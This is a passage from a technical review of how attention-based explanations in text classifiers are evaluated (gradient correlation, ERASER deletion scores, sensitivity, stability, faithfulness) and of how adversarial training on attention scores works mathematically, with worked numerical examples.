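$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(g_t - \bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (g_t - \bar g)^2}}$$

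The bars denote averages over the text. Suppose a five-word text has attention weights of 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and gradient importances of 0.90, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Both lists put the first word far ahead but rank the other four in opposite orders. The lists agree on the four pairs that include the first word and disagree on the other six, so τ is (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2, which is slightly less agreement than expected by chance. Pearson's $r$ is about 0.998, which is almost perfect agreement, because the first word lies so far from the average that it contributes most of the sum.

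Kitada and Iyatomi gave their reasons for the change in *解釈可能な敵対的摂動を用いた頑健な注意機構の学習* (2020), a short conference paper in Japanese. They observed that word rankings by attention and by gradient generally don't match, and argued that whether "movie" ranks above "good" hardly matters for interpretation. In their 2021 paper, they added that the order of low-ranked words is mostly noise, a criticism they credit to Mohankumar and colleagues (2020).

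The argument about noise is sound. In a review of 171 words, the average length in their IMDB data, most pairs consist of two unimportant words, and nobody reading a heat map cares about their order. But Jain and Wallace had already reported the mismatch between rankings, so it is a reason to change the measure only if the mismatched words are unimportant. "Movie" and "good" are an odd example because only "good" is evidence about a review, and a reader would want to know if a network ranked "movie" above it.

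The choice of coefficient greatly affects the results. For the hockey and baseball posts of 20 Newsgroups, Jain and Wallace found a τ of 0.08 to 0.13 between attention and gradients. Kitada and Iyatomi trained the same architecture on the same dataset, without adversarial training, and found an $r$ of 0.891. They split the data differently, but that can hardly explain such a gap. In the 2020 paper, the vanilla correlations on four classification datasets were already between 0.79 and 0.89. The value for film-review sentences (SST) is 0.852 there but 0.652 in the 2021 paper, while the other three are identical. The 2020 table also has 0.852 for Attention AT on SST, so the earlier vanilla figure may be a copying error.

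Pearson's $r$ changes with the sharpness of the attention weights as well as their order, a weakness that matters for adversarial training. For example, attention weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and gradient importances of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give an $r$ of 0.77. Doubling every attention score before the softmax changes the weights to 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03 and raises $r$ to 0.86, although the ranking and τ stay the same. (In a real network the gradients would shift too.) If attention and gradient each put nearly everything on one word, $r$ is close to 1 when the word is the same and about $-1/(T-1)$ when it isn't. The average over many texts is then roughly the share of texts in which the top words match, which is much less informative than agreement about the whole heat map. Reporting both coefficients would separate a better ranking from sharper weights.

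### Deleting the highlighted words

A more direct test is to delete the words that an explanation highlights and see what happens to the prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two standard scores. ERASER is a benchmark of seven English datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label, and such a set of marked words is called a rationale. For a text $x$, a rationale $r$ taken from an explanation, and the network's probability $m(\cdot)_j$ for the label $j$ that it originally predicted,

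$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the predicted probability falls when the rationale (the highlighted words) is removed from the text, and a high value is good. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only the rationale is kept, and a low value is good. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being negative. If the probability falls to 0.40 without the rationale, comprehensiveness is 0.55. If it is 0.90 with the rationale alone, sufficiency is 0.05.

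Attention gives every word some weight, so a researcher has to decide how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues either take as many words as people marked on average in the dataset, or average the score over cut-offs at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. These percentages suit long documents, but an SST sentence has about 18 words, so the top 5% is less than one word.

Redundancy is a problem here, as it was for Serrano and Smith's single removals. If "waste" and "horrible" are each enough for a negative label, highlighting only "waste" gives near-zero comprehensiveness but good sufficiency, which is one reason to report both scores.

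The scores depend on the network as well as the explanation. A robust network will keep its prediction when words are deleted, so its comprehensiveness will be low even if its heat maps are accurate. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also report the scores for randomly chosen words. This baseline matters most when researchers compare networks trained in different ways, as Hu and colleagues do. A fair comparison would measure how much better each network's attention does than random deletion in the same network.

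Researchers also have to delete equal amounts. Taking the top $k$ words ensures this, but newer "soft" tests do not. Soft tests keep each word with probability equal to its importance score $s_i$ and otherwise replace its embedding with zeros. Sufficiency then depends on how close the output stays to the original, relative to the change when every embedding is zero. Comprehensiveness keeps each word with probability $1 - s_i$, so important words tend to be zeroed out.

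Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that an explanation with higher scores overall keeps more words and can look better for that reason alone. Raw attention weights would be an extreme case. They sum to one, so the test would keep one word per text on average, however long the text is. Huang and Chan's remedy is to raise all the scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen for each explanation so that

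$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of words and $\pi$ is the share to be kept. Raising scores to a power preserves their order. Every explanation now keeps the same expected number of words, and the researcher repeats the test for values of $\pi$ from 0 to 1.

Huang and Chan also run each test twice, once letting the network recompute its attention on the disturbed text and once holding the attention at its original values. When the network recomputes its attention, deleting "waste" may move the weight to "horrible", so the result includes the network's ability to adapt. When the attention is held fixed, the result is mostly the effect of the missing content. The test was designed for large language models, but the distinction applies equally to a recurrent classifier.

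### Disturbing the highlighted words

Deleting words leaves broken sentences unlike anything in the training data. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, therefore proposed a test that leaves every word in place. It adds a disturbance $\delta$ to the embeddings of the highlighted words only, and measures how large $\delta$ must be to change the predicted label:

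$$S(r) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_F \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(e(x) + \delta) \neq y$$

Here $e(x)$ is the matrix of word embeddings, $f$ is the network, $y$ is its original prediction, and $\delta$ is zero for every word outside the rationale $r$. The size $\|\delta\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $\delta$. Yin and colleagues call this score sensitivity. Lower is better, because a small disturbance should be enough to change the prediction if the words in the rationale are the ones that matter. They cannot compute the minimum exactly, so they approximate it with projected gradient descent, which searches in many small steps within a fixed bound for a disturbance that changes the prediction. They adjust the bound to find the smallest one for which the search succeeds. They repeat this for rationales of different sizes and take the area under the resulting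 curve.

The score is useful for comparing several explanations of one network, but a lower score does not show that one network is more interpretable than another. A fragile network changes its label after a tiny disturbance to almost any words, so its score is low whatever its attention highlights. Hu and colleagues also use the score to compare networks, assuming that a more interpretable model should have lower sensitivity. Word AT could raise the score by training a network to withstand disturbed embeddings, and under that assumption the network would seem less interpretable.

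Sensitivity also favours gradients almost by construction. Suppose the network is roughly linear near the text, the predicted label leads by a margin $M$, and the gradient of that margin with respect to word $t$ is $G_t$. The smallest disturbance that removes the lead is then

$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{\sum_{t \in r} \|G_t\|^2}}$$

so the $k$ words with the largest gradients always give the best possible score.

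### Are gradients a fair yardstick?

Correlation with gradients is informative only if gradients are themselves a good guide to what the network uses. Yin and colleagues tested several explanations of BERT, a transformer, and of a recurrent classifier, though attention weights were not among them. Besides the scores above, they measured whether each explanation stays the same when the text changes in an unimportant way. They replaced words with synonyms, choosing the replacements that changed the importance ranking most, but only as long as the output stayed nearly the same and the number of replaced words stayed within a limit. They then compared the old and new rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the order is unchanged. For BERT on film-review sentences, the results included these:

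| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Sensitivity (low is good) | Stability (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.371 | 0.286 | 0.546 | 0.850 |
| Gradient times input | 0.257 | 0.371 | 0.814 | 0.336 |
| Replacing one word at a time | 0.498 | 0.208 | 0.655 | 0.604 |
| Random scores | 0.202 | 0.412 | 0.853 | −0.343 |

The gradient norm, which is the $g_t$ defined above, is fairly stable. Multiplying the gradient by the word's embedding, another common way to turn it into a single number, gives an explanation that is much less stable and hardly better than random on the other tests. A paper that reports only "correlation with gradients" therefore leaves out something important. (Random scores come out negative on stability because the search picks the worst case it can find.)

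In this table, each method also does best on the test that most resembles it. Replacing single words scores well when the test deletes words, and the gradient norm scores well when the test makes small changes to embeddings. Gradients describe only the effect of tiny changes, so they can be close to zero even at an important word if the network's confidence is already so high that a small change barely affects its output, a problem called saturation.

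The comparison with attention also has two problems of its own. First, a word's gradient partly depends on its attention weight, so sharper attention can sharpen the gradients at the same words, and $r$ may rise without any independent confirmation that those words matter. Second, training changes the gradients along with the attention. Training with random noise in the attention scores improved predictions but lowered the correlation, and Kitada and Iyatomi think this was because the noise smoothed out the gradients. If so, a rise or fall in the correlation need not mean that attention got better or worse.

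Still, gradients are a reasonable check on attention. Serrano and Smith needed fewer removals to change a model's decision when they chose what to remove by gradient rather than by attention, and DeYoung and colleagues found higher comprehensiveness for gradients than for attention on all seven datasets. Agreement with gradients is some evidence that attention is faithful, but it needs support from a test that does not use gradients.

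### Agreement with people

Human rationales provide a yardstick outside the network. DeYoung and colleagues use three scores for agreement with them.

Token F1 treats every word separately. Precision is the share of highlighted words that people also marked, recall is the share of marked words that the explanation highlighted, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

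Intersection-over-union (IoU) F1 works with whole phrases. For a highlighted phrase $A$ and a marked phrase $B$,

$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is the number of words they share divided by the number of words in either. DeYoung and colleagues count a phrase as a match if its IoU with some marked phrase exceeds 0.5, and then compute F1 from the matches. Suppose people marked "a waste of time" and the explanation highlights only "waste". Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.25, which gives a token F1 of 0.4. The IoU is also 0.25, so the phrase does not match and IoU F1 is zero. This is hard on attention, which often highlights isolated words.

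*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) computes IoU F1 without the threshold. It averages the best IoU of every phrase, so the same highlight would score 0.25 instead of zero. Two papers can therefore report different IoU F1 scores for identical heat maps.

Both F1 scores require a cut-off between highlighted and ordinary words. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids choosing one. The curve plots precision against recall as the cut-off drops from the highest weight to the lowest, so the area depends only on how the weights rank the words. For random weights, AUPRC is about equal to the share of words that people marked, so 0.4 can be good in one dataset and poor in another.

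People do not fully agree with one another either. In ERASER, individual annotators had an average F1 against the majority of 0.80 for film reviews and 0.62 for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. In some datasets, people marked enough evidence to justify the label but not all of it, so an explanation can lose precision by highlighting valid evidence that nobody marked.

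All three scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness, and the two can diverge. DeYoung and colleagues trained networks that combine BERT with a recurrent encoder and the kind of attention that Kitada and Iyatomi use. They then scored attention, gradients and random importance values for each network:

| Dataset | AUPRC: attention | AUPRC: gradients | AUPRC: random | Comprehensiveness: attention | Comprehensiveness: gradients | Comprehensiveness: random |
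|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.058 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.244 | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.186 | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.081 |

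Attention agrees with people slightly better than gradients do on four of these five datasets, but its comprehensiveness is lower than that of gradients on all five and close to random on most. So a method can improve agreement with people without making the weights more faithful, or the reverse.

On the two remaining datasets, which have thousands of words per text and use a simpler network without BERT, attention seems to score far higher, with an AUPRC of 0.506 against 0.016 and 0.525 against 0.072. These values may be an artefact of attention weights that were almost all tied, which would leave hardly any ranking to score. If every word has the same score, the precision-recall curve has only two points, and joining them with a straight line gives an area of $(1 + p)/2$, where $p$ is the share of marked words. Judging by the random scores, $p$ is about 0.014 and 0.074 in these datasets,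 which would give areas of 0.507 and 0.537, close to the values for attention.

### Measuring stability

The usual measure of attention stability is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the weights before and after a change. If $a$ and $a'$ are the two sets of weights and $m$ is their average, $(a + a')/2$, then

$$\text{JSD}(a, a') = \frac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(a \,\|\, m) + \frac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(a' \,\|\, m), \qquad \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \ln \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

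For weights of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the average is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). Each KL term is 0.7 ln 1.75 + 0.1 ln 0.25, or about 0.25, so the JSD is also about 0.25. That is only about a third of the maximum of 0.69, even though the highest and lowest weights have swapped places.

Prediction stability needs a different measure, because the output is a distribution over labels instead of words. The total variation distance between two predictions is

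$$\text{TVD}(\hat y, \hat y') = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j} |\hat y_j - \hat y'_j|$$

With two labels, the total variation distance (TVD) is the change in the probability of either one. In Hu and colleagues' example of the horrible film, the two synonyms lowered the vanilla network's probability of "negative" from 0.999 to 0.408, a TVD of 0.59.

Hu and colleagues report 0.230 for this example. Their tables also contain TVD values above 20 and comprehensiveness values near 6, although neither score can exceed 1 under their formulas. The tables might be reporting percentages, but that would not explain the value in the example. Comparisons between methods within a column may still hold, but the absolute values are not safe to interpret.

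A heat map can also change in a way that JSD barely registers. Weights of (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) have different top words but a JSD below 0.0001. Top-$k$ overlap is a simple way to detect this. If $T_k(a)$ is the set of the $k$ words with the highest weights,

$$V_k(a, a') = \frac{|T_k(a) \cap T_k(a')|}{k}$$

Hu and colleagues use $k = 7$. The top $k$ words in two unrelated rankings of $T$ words overlap by $k/T$ on average, which is 0.37 for a sentence of 19 words, so a moderate overlap on short sentences is weak evidence that the rankings agree. The score also doesn't depend on how words are ordered within the top $k$.

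These formulas are meaningful only if researchers specify what changed between $a$ and $a'$. Hu and colleagues add random noise to the embedding of one word, replace words with their closest synonyms, or retrain the network from another seed. Random noise is a mild test. Yin and colleagues use a stricter one, searching for the most disruptive synonyms.

Yin and colleagues also require the output to stay nearly constant, which Hu and colleagues do not. The condition is sensible because if a synonym turns a negative prediction into a positive one, the network has treated the two sentences differently, and a faithful heat map should change. A high JSD in that case reflects unstable predictions, not a faulty explanation. Comparisons across seeds have a similar problem, since two equally accurate networks may have learned to rely on different words, and accurate explanations of them would then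 differ. Variation across seeds is therefore weak evidence that a heat map misdescribes its own network.

### Why stability alone is not enough

If a network gives every word the same weight, $1/T$, its JSD is always zero because synonym replacement, noise and changes of seed don't affect the weights. Such networks can also predict well, as Wiegreffe and Pinter found on the news datasets. Judged by accuracy and JSD alone, this attention mechanism would be almost ideal, but its heat map is a uniform grey that doesn't distinguish one word from another.

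Less extreme networks gain from the same effect. If a network halves all its attention scores, the weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) flatten to about (0.52, 0.28, 0.20), and their JSD from the reversed weights falls from 0.25 to 0.08, even though the ranking is just as unstable. Flattening improves JSD, whereas sharpening tends to improve Pearson's correlation with gradients when the top words agree. A method that improves only one of these measures may have changed only the scale of the scores, so improving both is more impressive.

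Uniform attention is easy to detect with the other measures. Its correlation with gradients is undefined because the weights do not vary, and with ties broken at random, its comprehensiveness is no better than that of random words. Hu and colleagues build a safeguard into their definition of stable attention. They require the new weights $\tilde a$ to meet three conditions for every text:

$$D_1\big(\hat y(\tilde a), \hat y(a)\big) \le \gamma, \qquad V_k(\tilde a, a) \ge \beta, \qquad D_2\big(\hat y(\tilde a), \hat y(\tilde a + \delta)\big) \le \alpha \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\| \le R$$

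Here $a$ stands for the vanilla weights, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ measure the difference between two predictions. The new weights must give nearly the same predictions as vanilla attention, share most of its top words, and keep the prediction steady when the weights are disturbed. The overlap condition rules out uniform attention, but it also assumes that vanilla attention picks the right words, which is the point in dispute. If vanilla attention picks the wrong words, the definition requires the stable version to keep most of them. Hu and colleagues also write that $\gamma = 0$ would make the two sets of weights identical, but identical predictions do not require identical weights, as the search for adversarial attention shows.

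### When does a test count?

Most of these tests change something and observe the effect, so their value depends on whether the network's response is meaningful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) includes this requirement in its definition of faithfulness, which is relative to a particular network, a family of changes that a researcher might make, and a tolerance $\xi$. An explanation is faithful if it satisfies two conditions.

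- **Agreement:** the explanation predicts the effect of each change. If it implies that the output for label $y$ will change by $\hat\Delta \ell_y$ and the actual change is $\Delta \ell_y$, then $|\Delta \ell_y - \hat\Delta \ell_y| \le \xi$.
- **Validity:** the changes belong to a family that the network was trained on or explicitly regularised for.

The output $\ell_y$ is the value before the network converts it into a probability. If an explanation implies that removing "waste" will lower $\ell_y$ by 2.0 and it falls by 1.9, the predicted and actual changes agree within a tolerance of 0.2. This agreement counts only if the network has learned to handle missing words. Otherwise, the drop of 1.9 may just reflect how the network responds to unfamiliar input.

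On this definition, the two usual measures, gradients and deletion tests, are both inadequate for an ordinary network. Gradients fail on agreement because they measure the effect of a tiny change, which need not predict the effect of removing a word unless the network is close to linear over that range. Deletion tests lack validity, since the network was never trained on texts with missing words. Huang and Chan's correction equalises the amount of deleted text but does not solve this problem, because the network was not trained on zeroed embeddings either. Madsen and colleagues solve it by hiding random words during training, so that a missing word becomes a normal input.

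Attention weights are always positive, so they provide no testable prediction of which label a word supports. With a simple linear output layer, the product $a_t(\theta \cdot h_t)$ is more informative because it equals the amount the output changes when a researcher sets $a_t$ to zero. But the weights never sum to less than one during training, so this change is not a valid measure of the word's effect. Serrano and Smith rescale the remaining weights to restore the sum, though a softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero either.

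Madsen and colleagues work for Guide Labs, which built its own language model to meet this definition, so other approaches unsurprisingly do badly by it. The definition also treats validity as all or nothing, although a network may be partly prepared for a change. Even so, it clarifies what adversarial training contributes. Attention AT trains a network on disturbed attention scores, which makes small disturbances to those scores a valid test of that network. Word AT does the same for embeddings. Neither method trains on missing words, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency remain as doubtful as before. Some comparisons also become uneven, because a test that disturbs attention may be valid for the network trained with Attention AT but invalid for the vanilla network it is compared with.

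## How does adversarial training act on attention scores?

Attention AT uses one extra gradient to find a harmful disturbance of the attention scores, just as Word AT does for word embeddings. Miyato and colleagues also applied virtual adversarial training (VAT) to embeddings (Word VAT). Miyato had first developed VAT for images with other co-authors, and *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) describes it in full. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2018) then restricted the disturbance of each embedding to directions towards other words, so that a person can read it as a word substitution. Kitada and Iyatomi call the restricted versions Word iAT and Word iVAT. Their own methods apply all four ideas to attention scores instead of embeddings.

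### Attention AT step by step

Let $\tilde a$ be the list of the $T$ attention scores of a text, and let $\mathcal L(\tilde a, y)$ be the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label $y$. Attention AT looks for the disturbance $r$, one number per word, that raises the loss most:

$$r_{\text{AT}} = \underset{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \mathcal L(\tilde a + r,\, y)$$

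The limit $\epsilon$ applies to the length $\|r\|_2$ of the whole list, not to each word's entry. Kitada and Iyatomi approximate the answer by treating the loss as if it were linear near the current scores. A linear function rises fastest along its gradient, which gives

$$r_{\text{AT}} = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_{\tilde a}\,\mathcal L(\tilde a, y)$$

For each labelled text, training then goes as follows:

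1. Compute the hidden states, scores, attention weights, prediction and loss in the ordinary way.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the scores, keeping the parameters fixed.
3. Rescale $g$ to length $\epsilon$ and add it to the scores, which gives $\tilde a_{\text{adv}} = \tilde a + r_{\text{AT}}$.
4. Apply the softmax to the disturbed scores, form the new weighted sum, and compute the loss again with the same label.
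5. Adjust all the parameters to reduce the combined loss

$$\tilde{\mathcal L} = \mathcal L(\tilde a, y) + \lambda\,\mathcal L(\tilde a_{\text{adv}}, y)$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much the disturbed copy of the text counts. Kitada and Iyatomi used $\lambda = 1$ throughout, so the clean and disturbed copies count equally. In step 5 the disturbance is a constant, so, as in Word AT, the update does not account for how the disturbance would change with different parameters.

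Attention AT takes less compute than Word AT because the disturbance enters after the encoder. Step 4 repeats only the softmax, the weighted sum and the output layer, whereas Word AT must rerun the whole recurrent encoder on the disturbed embeddings.

Searching for the worst direction also matters less for scores than for embeddings. A random disturbance of length 1 in $n$ dimensions typically has a component of about $1/\sqrt n$ along any given direction. A typical SST sentence has 18 scores and 18 × 300 = 5,400 embedding entries, so random noise has about 24% of the worst-case effect when added to the scores, but only 1.4% when added to the embeddings. This may be why random noise in the scores improved predictions almost as much as Attention AT did in Kitada and Iyatomi's experiments.

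### Which words does the disturbance move?

The gradient has a simple form for a two-label classifier with a linear output layer. Write $s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$ for the evidence at position $t$ before weighting, which is positive if it favours the positive label. The log-odds of the positive label are then

$$z = \sum_t a_t s_t$$

and its probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose the score of word $t$ rises slightly. Per unit of increase, the softmax raises $a_t$ by $a_t(1-a_t)$ and lowers every other weight $a_k$ by $a_k a_t$. Adding up the effects on $z$ gives

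$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial \tilde a_t} = a_t s_t - a_t \sum_k a_k s_k = a_t\,(s_t - \bar s), \qquad \bar s = \sum_k a_k s_k$$

so what matters is how far the evidence of a word lies from the weighted average. The derivative of the loss with respect to $z$ is $p - y$, where $y$ is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one. The gradient in Attention AT is therefore

$$g_t = (p - y)\,a_t\,(s_t - \bar s)$$

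The factor $p - y$ is the same for every word. Rescaling to length $\epsilon$ removes its size and leaves only its sign, so the disturbance is equally long whether the network is confident or unsure about a text. For a positive text the sign is negative, so Attention AT lowers the scores of words with more favourable evidence than average and raises the scores of the rest, in proportion to their attention weights. The entries of the disturbance sum to zero, which is efficient because raising all the scores equally would leave the softmax unchanged.

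For example, suppose a positive text of three words has attention scores of 0, 0 and 1 and evidence of 0, 0 and 4. The attention weights are 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58, the log-odds are 2.30, and the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.909. The values of $a_t(s_t - \bar s)$ are −0.49, −0.49 and 0.98. For $\epsilon = 1$ the disturbance is (0.41, 0.41, −0.82), which changes the scores to 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18. The weights become 0.36, 0.36 and 0.29, so the third word goes from having the most attention to having the least. The probability of the correct label falls to 0.758 and the loss rises from 0.095 to 0.277.

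In this symmetrical example, the single gradient gives the exact worst case, but in general it can miss the most damaging change when $\epsilon$ is large. A word with an attention weight near zero has a gradient near zero, no matter how strongly its evidence contradicts the label. But if that evidence is strong and $\epsilon$ is large enough, the worst disturbance would raise the word's score until it had nearly all the attention. This matters because Kitada and Iyatomi tried values of $\epsilon$ up to 30, which is enormous for numbers that go through an exponential.

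Large disturbances of attention nevertheless do limited harm. The weights still sum to one, so the log-odds stay between the lowest and the highest evidence in the text. In the example, no disturbance of the scores can push the probability below 0.5, because no word has evidence below zero. Word AT has no such limit, since a large enough change to an embedding can produce hidden states unlike those of any real text. This difference probably explains much of Kitada and Iyatomi's finding that accuracy depended far less on $\epsilon$ under Attention AT than under Word AT.

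### Why VAT starts from a random disturbance

Attention VAT replaces the correct label with the network's own prediction. Let $p(\tilde a)$ be the predicted distribution over labels. Attention VAT looks for the disturbance that changes this distribution most, as measured by the KL divergence:

$$r_{\text{VAT}} = \underset{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \text{KL}\big(p(\tilde a)\,\|\,p(\tilde a + r)\big)$$

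Kitada and Iyatomi then minimise the ordinary loss on labelled texts plus $\lambda$ times the average divergence over labelled and unlabelled texts, again with $\lambda = 1$. "Virtual" refers to the prediction used in place of the missing label. Miyato and colleagues consider this substitution reasonable when there are enough labelled examples, because the network's prediction should then be close to the truth.

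The one-gradient shortcut fails here if it starts from the undisturbed scores. Without a disturbance, the two distributions are equal, so the divergence between them is zero. Since the divergence can never be negative, zero is its minimum, and its gradient there is also zero. Rescaling that gradient to length $\epsilon$ would mean dividing zero by zero.

Miyato and colleagues get around the problem by moving a tiny distance away from the minimum first. They draw a random direction $d$ of length 1, disturb the input by $\xi d$ with $\xi = 10^{-6}$, compute the gradient at that point, and rescale it to length $\epsilon$. This works because the divergence is shaped like a bowl near its minimum:

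$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H\, r$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The gradient at $\xi d$ is about $\xi H d$. Multiplying a vector by $H$ turns it towards the direction in which the bowl is steepest, and this is the direction in which the prediction is most sensitive. Repeating the multiplication, a procedure called power iteration, would turn it further. Miyato and colleagues found that one round was enough on their image datasets, and that training with VAT costs at most about three times as much as ordinary training. Kitada and Iyatomi cite this approximation for Attention VAT without restating the random start.

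### Attention AT and Attention VAT compared

With two labels, one round is exact for small disturbances. Let $v$ be the list of values $v_t = a_t(s_t - \bar s)$. The matrix of second derivatives is then

$$H = p(1-p)\, v v^\top$$

and multiplying any $d$ by it gives $p(1-p)(v \cdot d)\,v$, a multiple of $v$. The disturbance in Attention VAT is therefore

$$r_{\text{VAT}} = \pm\,\epsilon\,\frac{v}{\|v\|_2}$$

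which lies on the same line as the one in Attention AT. The two methods differ in how they get the sign. In Attention AT the label decides it, so that the disturbance always works against the correct answer. In Attention VAT the sign is that of $v \cdot d$, which is a coin toss because $d$ is random.

In the three-word example, Attention VAT adds either (0.41, 0.41, −0.82) or its opposite to the scores. The first is the disturbance from Attention AT, which lowers the probability from 0.909 to 0.758 and has a divergence of about 0.076. The opposite one raises the probability to 0.964 and has a divergence of only about 0.031. The bowl approximation gives 0.059 for both, so it does not distinguish them. About half of the disturbances in Attention VAT in this example therefore have a divergence well below the worst case.

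The argument also holds for more complicated output layers and for embeddings, because a two-label prediction always depends on a single number, the log-odds. AT and VAT both perturb the attention scores or embeddings along the gradient of that number. With three or more labels, the prediction can change in several independent ways, and the AT and VAT directions generally differ. The equivalence therefore applies to the sentiment and two-topic news tasks, but not to SNLI, which has three labels, or to the CNN questions, which have hundreds of possible answers.

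On two-label tasks, VAT mainly adds the use of unlabelled text. Sato and colleagues' results for embeddings fit this. With extra unlabelled reviews, Word VAT had a lower error than Word AT on all three of their two-label sentiment datasets: IMDB (5.69% against 6.12%), electronics reviews (5.66% against 5.94%) and Rotten Tomatoes (14.26% against 15.84%). In grammatical error detection, where each word is either right or wrong and they had no large pool of unlabelled text, Word VAT scored slightly lower than Word AT (41.81 against 42.28 on a variant of the F1 score). With more labels, the pattern is less regular. Word VAT did worse than Word AT on a news dataset with 55 topics, despite ample unlabelled text. On handwritten digits, Miyato and colleagues found VAT slightly better than AT with labelled images alone (an error of 0.64% against 0.71%).

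Miyato and colleagues showed how unlabelled examples can help by training a small network on 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. Early in training, the boundary between the two labels ran through clusters of points, where a small disturbance could change the prediction. Penalising that sensitivity moved the boundary into the gaps between clusters, so the network gave unlabelled points the same label as nearby labelled ones. In Miyato's experiments with film reviews, networks trained with Word AT, which uses only labelled data, eventually overfitted even the task of resisting disturbances. This did not happen with Word VAT, which also uses unlabelled data.

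Attention VAT encourages a more limited kind of smoothness. Perturbing the attention scores of an unlabelled text only produces different weighted averages of the same hidden states. The method trains the network to give those averages the same label, but does not directly train it to behave smoothly across texts with different words.

### What the disturbed loss changes in the network

The loss on the disturbed text affects both the scores and the evidence. For the three-word example, the table shows how much each part of the loss would change them per unit of learning rate if training could adjust the two separately. The values follow from the gradient formula and the derivative of the loss with respect to $s_t$, which is $(p-y)\,a_t$ for the clean text.

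| Part of the loss | Score, third word | Score, each other word | Evidence, third word | Evidence, each other word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | +0.089 | −0.044 | +0.052 | +0.019 |
| Attention AT | +0.197 | −0.099 | +0.069 | +0.086 |
| Attention VAT, probability lowered | +0.123 | −0.062 | +0.043 | +0.054 |
| Attention VAT, probability raised | −0.032 | +0.016 | −0.045 | −0.005 |

Ordinary training widens the gap between the score of the useful third word and the other scores. The disturbed copy in Attention AT widens it more than twice as fast, which would make the heat map sharper. But it also increases the evidence at the other two positions faster than at the third word, because those positions have more of the attention in the disturbed copy. Ordinary training increases the evidence faster at the third word. Attention AT therefore sharpens the attention weights but also spreads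 the evidence across positions, which makes the prediction depend less on the weights. A recurrent encoder can spread evidence easily.

The changes are smaller in Attention VAT, and they partly reverse when the coin toss goes the other way. Attention AT always rewards a higher probability for the correct label, while Attention VAT only rewards keeping the prediction at its clean value, here 0.909.

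Both changes make the disturbance less harmful, since the values $a_t(s_t - \bar s)$ all go to zero if one word has nearly all the attention or every word has the same evidence. Suppose the third score were 10 instead of 1. Its attention weight would be 0.9999, a disturbance of length 1 would reduce it only to 0.9997, and the probability would stay at 0.982. The network could get this protection by inflating its scores, without learning anything new about which words matter.

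Miyato and colleagues anticipated the same problem in Word AT, where a network could make any disturbance of fixed size negligible by learning embeddings with very large values. They prevented this by normalising the embeddings to a mean of zero and a variance of one across the vocabulary. The equations for the attention methods include no such normalisation of the scores. Kitada and Iyatomi do penalise large parameters in general, but with a coefficient of only $10^{-5}$.

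### The "interpretable" variants

Attention iAT builds the disturbance from the differences between the attention scores. For each word $t$, Kitada and Iyatomi list the differences between its score and the score of every word $k$ in the text, then rescale the list to length 1:

$$d_t = (\tilde a_t - \tilde a_1,\ \dots,\ \tilde a_t - \tilde a_T), \qquad \tilde d_t = \frac{d_t}{\|d_t\|_2}$$

They multiply the entries by coefficients $\alpha_{t,k}$ and add up the products, which gives the disturbance of the word's score:

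$$r_t(\alpha) = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \alpha_{t,k}\,\tilde d_{t,k}$$

The method then looks for the coefficients that raise the loss most, with $\|\alpha\|_2 \le \epsilon$, and approximates them with one gradient as before:

$$\alpha = \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_\alpha \mathcal L}{\|\nabla_\alpha \mathcal L\|_2}$$

Attention iVAT does the same but uses the KL divergence instead of the loss, so it needs no labels. Training is otherwise the same as in Attention AT and Attention VAT.

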